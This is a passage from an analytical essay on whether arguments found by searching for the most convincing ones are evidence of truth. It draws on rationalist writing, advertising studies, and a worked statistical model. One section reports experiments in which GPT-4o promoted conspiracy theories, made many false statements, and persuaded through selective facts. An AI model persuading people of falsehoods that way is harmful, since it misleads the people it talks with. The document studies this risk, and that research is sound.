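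The true price could be well above or below that range. Reply rates and conversation lengths don't show how many minds the texts changed. A randomized test could measure this, but it would have to count everyone the campaign texted, including those who never replied. Fewer than 2% of recipients replied, so a 3-point effect on those who did would shift the whole group's average by about 0.05 points, which is too small for even a survey of 100,000 people to detect.

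## What these results imply about arguments selected to convince

A campaign starts with a conclusion, that people should vote for its candidate, and looks for whatever moves them towards it. Prosecutors, company founders seeking investment and promoters of conspiracy theories can look for arguments in the same way. The worry about such searches has four steps:

1. Arguments for the same conclusion differ in how convincing they are.
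2. Someone who searches through enough of them will find a very convincing one.
3. An argument can be convincing even though its conclusion is false.
4. So an argument that a person or an AI system found by searching may seem strong and still persuade people of something false.

The experiments on ads and chatbots provide a lot of evidence about how much messages differ in persuasiveness and how much testing them to find the best ones helps, but much less about whether convincing arguments tend to be true, which is what someone who has just heard one needs to know.

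### What a one-sided case is worth as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, describes the problem in *The Bottom Line* with two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a "clever arguer", who writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with only the signs that favour box B. The arguer picked the conclusion before looking at the signs, so it reveals which owner paid more and may reveal nothing about the diamond. A curious person instead lists the signs on both boxes before writing down an estimate. That estimate is evidence about the diamond because different signs would have led to a different estimate.

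The signs that the clever arguer lists may all be real, though, and a listener has to do something with them. Yudkowsky's sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. What to conclude depends on how the speaker chose those flips:

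| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked the three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| Reports three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head | 6% |

In the first case, each head doubles the odds. In the last case, the other seven flips must have been tails. The same true statement can therefore be strong evidence for or against a conclusion.

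Arguments differ in quality as well as number. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), notes on the writer Gwern's website, includes a small model of this. The quality of arguments for a claim follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 and an average of 1.05 if the claim is true or 0.95 if it is false. An advocate with ten arguments presents the best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07.

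All four are better than the average argument for a true claim, and a listener who took them for a random sample would more than double the odds that the claim is true. But the advocate's other six arguments must all have scored below 1.07. A score that low is less likely for a true claim than for a false one, so each of the six cuts the odds by about a quarter. Taken together, the ten arguments should lower the odds to 40% of what they were. If the advocate had only six arguments to choose from, the same four should raise the odds by 29%. A listener who doesn't know how many arguments the advocate rejected can't tell whether to raise or lower the odds.

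A commenter on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* suggests becoming more confident in a claim only if the advocate's case is better than the one they would have made if the evidence were evenly balanced. This rule is hard to apply to an unfamiliar subject, because people don't know how good a case to expect.

Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. People who know a dispute well have usually heard their own side's best points, so a fact raised by an opponent should still count against their view. He thinks people should be most wary when they first hear an argument and hear only one side.

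### How little search has gained so far

Political messages differ in how persuasive they are, but often not by much. Even with perfect testing, the best of 1,000 presidential ads like those in the Swayable archive would be only about 2.3 times as persuasive as the average. Testing 1,000 ads instead of ten would only about double the best ad's lead over the average.

The winning ad would also lose most of its effect outside the survey. Even if it kept its whole relative advantage, it would gain about one vote per 9,000 viewings at home, compared with one per 20,000 for an average ad, and some of those voters would change their minds again before the election. That improvement would be valuable to an advertiser with an enormous audience, but the ad would be very unlikely to change any one viewer's vote.

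The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks there is a general reason for such small effects. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) argues that evolution should not have left people very gullible, because gullible people would be misled too often. It reviews experiments in which people check whether a message fits what they already believe and trust a source more if it seems competent and well-meaning. Sperber, Clément and colleagues call these checks "epistemic vigilance" in a paper of that name. A 2021 article, *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, even calls people "largely immune to mass persuasion".

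Simon and Altay (2025) apply this reasoning to generative AI and elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that AI did not cause the disruption that many people had predicted for the 2024 elections, and that an extra false story has no effect unless people see it, pay attention to it and trust its source. They point out that voters in Aggarwal and colleagues' field experiment saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months and barely changed their behaviour. They argue that demand for misinformation matters more than supply, because most people who read it already agree with it and go looking for it.

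Part of this case depends on how people use and trust chatbots, which may be changing. Simon and Altay cite a survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, writes that millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections. Both can be true, since 7% of a large country is millions of people. But if people come to trust chatbots as they trust a newspaper, distrust of the source will protect them less.

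### Being hard to persuade and being hard to fool

According to *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless they trust the source or the message provides good arguments. Someone who searches for convincing arguments is trying to meet the second condition. If the search finds arguments that seem good but aren't, this vigilance may not help much.

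Readers may also fail to discount an argument when they distrust its source. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment that gave people equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. The source didn't seem to affect how people rated the arguments. Mercier and Sperber expected this and think it is reasonable, because a mathematical proof is just as good if a scoundrel wrote it.

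A competent reader can judge a proof without considering the author's motives, because they can check every step. But when a case is built from selected facts, the reader can't see what the author left out, and the author's motives are one of the few clues. A reader who ignores them is like someone who treats selectively reported coin flips as a random sample. People may still give the argument less weight later, when they decide what to believe, and Mercier and Sperber also expect them to put less effort into understanding someone they don't respect.

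One way to avoid being fooled by arguments is to ignore them. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* recommends this for subjects the reader knows little about. When Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which proposed a new history of the ancient world, it seemed obviously correct to him. So did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He concludes that if false arguments in a field sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true, and the reader should stick to the experts' view.

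The drawback of this policy, as Alexander acknowledges, is that someone who never follows a strange argument will never discover that a basic assumption is wrong. Ordinary people may already have this problem to some extent. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis in which more than 194,000 people in 40 countries judged news stories. On average, people were good at telling true stories from false ones, but they were too sceptical of the true ones. Small persuasive effects can therefore come from people resisting good and bad arguments alike, so they are weak evidence that people can tell the two apart.

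### Do convincing arguments tend to be true?

dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects that arguing well for a false claim is difficult. For many false claims, a clever person with ordinary resources can't produce a convincing argument, so a convincing argument is at least weak evidence that its conclusion is true. This is compatible with Alexander's experience if false arguments are harder to make convincing in some fields than in others. It's easier to write a persuasive book about a lost period of ancient history than to persuade people that it's dark outside at noon. But dkl9's point depends on the arguer's resources, which grow when an AI system can write a thousand drafts overnight.

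In an experiment described by The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, psychologists judged whether arguments were plausible with roughly 80% accuracy, and students with about 70%. The students spotted only 60% of the implausible arguments and accepted the other 40%. If half the arguments were plausible, students accepted about 80% of the plausible ones, so a student's approval should double the odds that an argument is plausible.

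Being right about most arguments helps a student who meets one at random, but it gives little protection against someone searching for an argument that works. If a student has a 40% chance of accepting each implausible argument, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of accepting at least one out of ten is over 99%. For a psychologist who accepts only 20%, it is still 89%. Mistakes probably aren't fully independent, since someone who notices a trick once may notice it again, but a persistent searcher can still find an argument that fools a reader who is usually right.

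*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether truth gives a persuader an advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. An AI system then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation. According to an automated fact-check, 91% of the theories were false.

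The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracies just as readily, and the effects were again similar in both directions, at 12.9 and 11.9 points.

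People also rated the arguments for the conspiracies as slightly stronger, at 4.11 on a five-point scale compared with 3.84 for the arguments against. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person who heard the case for a conspiracy would have about a 59% chance of giving a higher rating than one who heard the case against. So in this experiment, an argument's perceived strength was a mildly misleading sign of its truth. This may be partly because participants picked theories they already found somewhat credible, so the AI was agreeing with them when it promoted a theory and challenging them when it argued against one.

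Very large changes in belief were more often toward the truth than away from it. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against a theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it. A person whose belief had just moved that much would have some reason to think the AI was arguing for the true side, with odds of a little over two to one. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because people started at about 55 and had more room to fall than to rise.

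When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its conversations against conspiracies still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but its conversations in favour now raised belief by only 4.55 points. In the conspiracy-promoting conversations, 5.9% of statements were clearly false, down from 22.8% with the same model in the second experiment. This supports dkl9's view that false claims are harder to defend, at least for a persuader who has to be accurate.

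Even so, an AI that made few clearly false statements persuaded people of conspiracy theories to some extent. It may have done so by choosing facts selectively, as the clever arguer does with the boxes. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a 2024 review, uses selective use of facts to illustrate why there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. A rule against false statements would reduce the harm but not eliminate it. People who want to deceive others also have no reason to give their AI that rule, although one newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the conspiracy theories.

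Simon and Altay were more hopeful in 2025. They cited an earlier experiment in which an AI reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's covert MK Ultra programme, and suggested that AI might be more persuasive when the evidence supports its claims. They also called the link between persuasiveness and accuracy an open question and noted that AI systems can cherry-pick facts. The newer experiments suggest that the advantage of arguing for the truth depends heavily on what the persuader is allowed to say.

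Costello and colleagues found that corrections work well. In the first experiment, they told people who had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its original level. Alexander found it much harder to judge between Velikovsky and his critics, perhaps because nobody in authority told him which book was deceptive.

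### Why ads may be a poor guide to arguments

A presidential ad has 30 seconds to change a viewer's mind about a candidate they have known of for years. A book or long conversation about an unfamiliar subject allows more time to build a case, and the audience often has no settled view. Consistent with this, ads have larger effects in races for lower offices, and campaigns seem to persuade more people on ballot measures, which have no party label.

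Consumer ads can also work without changing anyone's mind about anything important. Mercier makes this point in a passage quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of his *Not Born Yesterday*. Brands of toothpaste and milk are often nearly identical, so buyers lose nothing by letting an ad decide between them, even though the company gains a lot. The reviewer replies that this openness to minor cues also makes buyers easier to manipulate. Either way, a test of toothpaste ads measures how people choose when the choice hardly matters to them, so it is a poor guide to how they respond to an argument for giving up their savings or their religion.

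Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points, about 16 times the effect of an average presidential ad in a survey. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. The AI's advantage over people was larger among participants who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4. That supports the idea that people are more open to persuasion on unfamiliar questions, though the difference is modest.

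These results also show that it is risky to predict what a new kind of persuader can do from the spread among existing ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people individually. After they corrected for luck, the highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received coaching. An AI system achieved 13.9 points by making a much longer case at a much higher speed. In every group of human persuaders, the estimated chance that a new recruit would beat the AI was below one in 1,000. Someone who had tested only humans might have concluded that an effect as large as the AI's was practically out of reach.

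However, this isn't evidence that searching through arguments is powerful. The AI doesn't seem to have found a brilliant argument that the debaters had missed, and its lead disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. The conversation experiments show that people will change their minds a good deal on policy questions, but they don't show how much more a large search for better arguments would persuade them.

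Nobody has tested a million arguments on people and selected the most convincing. Campaigns test tens of drafts, and the retailer that Fang and colleagues studied sent millions of AI-written messages but didn't select the best ones. If the persuasiveness of arguments has a fat tail, as the effects of changes at Bing do, the best of a million might be far more convincing than anything researchers have tested.

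The experiments average over everyone who saw a message, so a small effect can also include a few people who changed their minds completely. Suppose an argument fully convinces one reader in 200 who had disagreed, and has no effect on anyone else. Its average effect is 0.5 points, less than that of a presidential ad. That would be a poor result for a national campaign, but people looking for a few converts can ignore everyone who isn't convinced. A cult that showed the argument to 10,000 people would gain 50 committed members, and a dishonest company may need to convince only one large investor.

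An investor or a judge making an important decision usually has more time and expertise than a survey respondent and often hears from the other side, which is somewhat reassuring. Courts rely on hearing both sides, and Yudkowsky thinks that two clever arguers on opposite sides can be almost as good as one honest inquirer when there are only two possible answers. When there are many, both sides may be wrong.

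### The best of a thousand arguments for a false claim

Suppose someone generates 1,000 arguments for a false claim and shows a reader only the most convincing one. The reader starts out thinking the claim is equally likely to be true or false. How convinced should the reader be?

The answer depends on how convincing arguments for true and false claims usually are. Suppose a reader scores arguments on an open-ended scale, where those for true claims average 60 and those for false claims average 50, both with a standard deviation of 10. These numbers are invented, but they give true claims a real advantage. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so if the reader sees only the best of 1,000 arguments for a false claim, it will typically score about 82.

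A score of 82 is much more common among arguments for true claims than for false ones, so a reader who thinks nobody selected this argument will conclude that the claim is 94% likely to be true. Suspecting some selection hardly helps. A reader who thinks the argument was the best of ten will put the probability at 93%, and one who thinks it was the best of 100 will put it at 82%.

A reader who knows that it was the best of 1,000 should be almost certain that the claim is false. If the claim were true, the best of 1,000 arguments would typically score about 92, and a score as low as 82 would almost never happen. An argument that sounds impressive alone can be disappointing as the result of such a large search. To calculate this, the reader multiplies the odds for an ordinary argument by a penalty for each of the 999 arguments that did worse:

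odds of truth = f_T(x)/f_F(x) × [F_T(x)/F_F(x)]^(k−1)

Here x is the argument's score and k is the number of arguments searched. f_T(x) and f_F(x) show how common that score is among arguments for true and false claims, and F_T(x) and F_F(x) are the shares of those arguments that score below it.

The reader can be this confident only under the assumption that arguments for false claims have the same spread as arguments for true ones, which might be wrong. People who argue for a false claim can invent evidence, so their best arguments might be unusually good even if their average argument is poor. The table varies only the spread for false claims and holds both averages and the spread for true claims fixed. In each row, the reader sees a typical best-of-1,000 argument for a false claim.

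| Spread for false claims | Score of the argument | Probability of truth if it seems an ordinary argument | Probability of truth knowing it is the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 94% | under 0.1% |
| 12 | 89 | 78% | 48% |
| 13 | 92 | 59% | 57% |
| 15 | 99 | 14% | 22% |

When the spread is 10, knowing about the search should completely reverse the reader's opinion. When it is 13, the best argument for a false claim scores about the same as the best argument for a true one, so even a reader who knows everything about the search learns almost nothing from the score. When it is 15, arguments this convincing come mostly from false claims, so the strength of the argument should make the reader suspicious.

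The right discount therefore depends on a small difference between two spreads, and advertising experiments have measured neither. They estimate how much ads differ in persuasiveness overall, without separating arguments for true conclusions from arguments for false ones. Separating them would often be impossible, because a conclusion like "vote for this candidate" isn't true or false. The same overall spread is also compatible with very different relationships between persuasiveness and truth.

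For example, suppose half of all arguments support true claims, and scores have an overall standard deviation of 10. If arguments for true and false claims have the same distribution of scores, a score gives no information about truth. If arguments for true claims instead average 56 and those for false claims average 44, with a standard deviation of 8 for each, the overall standard deviation is still 10, but an unselected argument that scores 60 is 6.5 times as likely to support a true claim as a false one. Dividing every score by 30 would reduce the overall standard deviation to about 0.33, nearly the same as that for presidential ads in percentage points, but wouldn't change how much information a score gives about truth in either case.

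Costello and colleagues compare the true and false sides, but their results don't show how much the arguments on each side vary in persuasiveness either. The variation in belief change they observed is between people, who also discussed different theories. To estimate the variation among arguments, researchers would have to show each argument to many people, and do this separately for true and false claims.

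The small gains from testing ads are therefore less reassuring than they seem. They show that search has added little persuasion in the settings researchers have tested, but not that a persuasive argument is likely to be true. If every argument moved every reader by 1 point, whether its conclusion was true or false, searching for a better one would add nothing, and a change of mind would still be no evidence of truth. Search can also add a lot of persuasion when persuasiveness is good evidence of truth. If arguments for true claims ranged from weak to overwhelming and arguments for false claims were always weak, searching would greatly help anyone defending the truth, and readers could safely trust an overwhelming argument.

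A reader can sometimes roughly estimate how convincing false arguments are in a particular field. Alexander stopped being convinced by Velikovsky after reading other authors who had equally impressive evidence for incompatible theories. Noah's Flood might be a memory of the fall of Atlantis or of a change in the Earth's orbit, but not of both. If five incompatible theories each have a convincing argument, at least four of those arguments support a false conclusion, and the reader should give the next convincing argument in that field very little weight.
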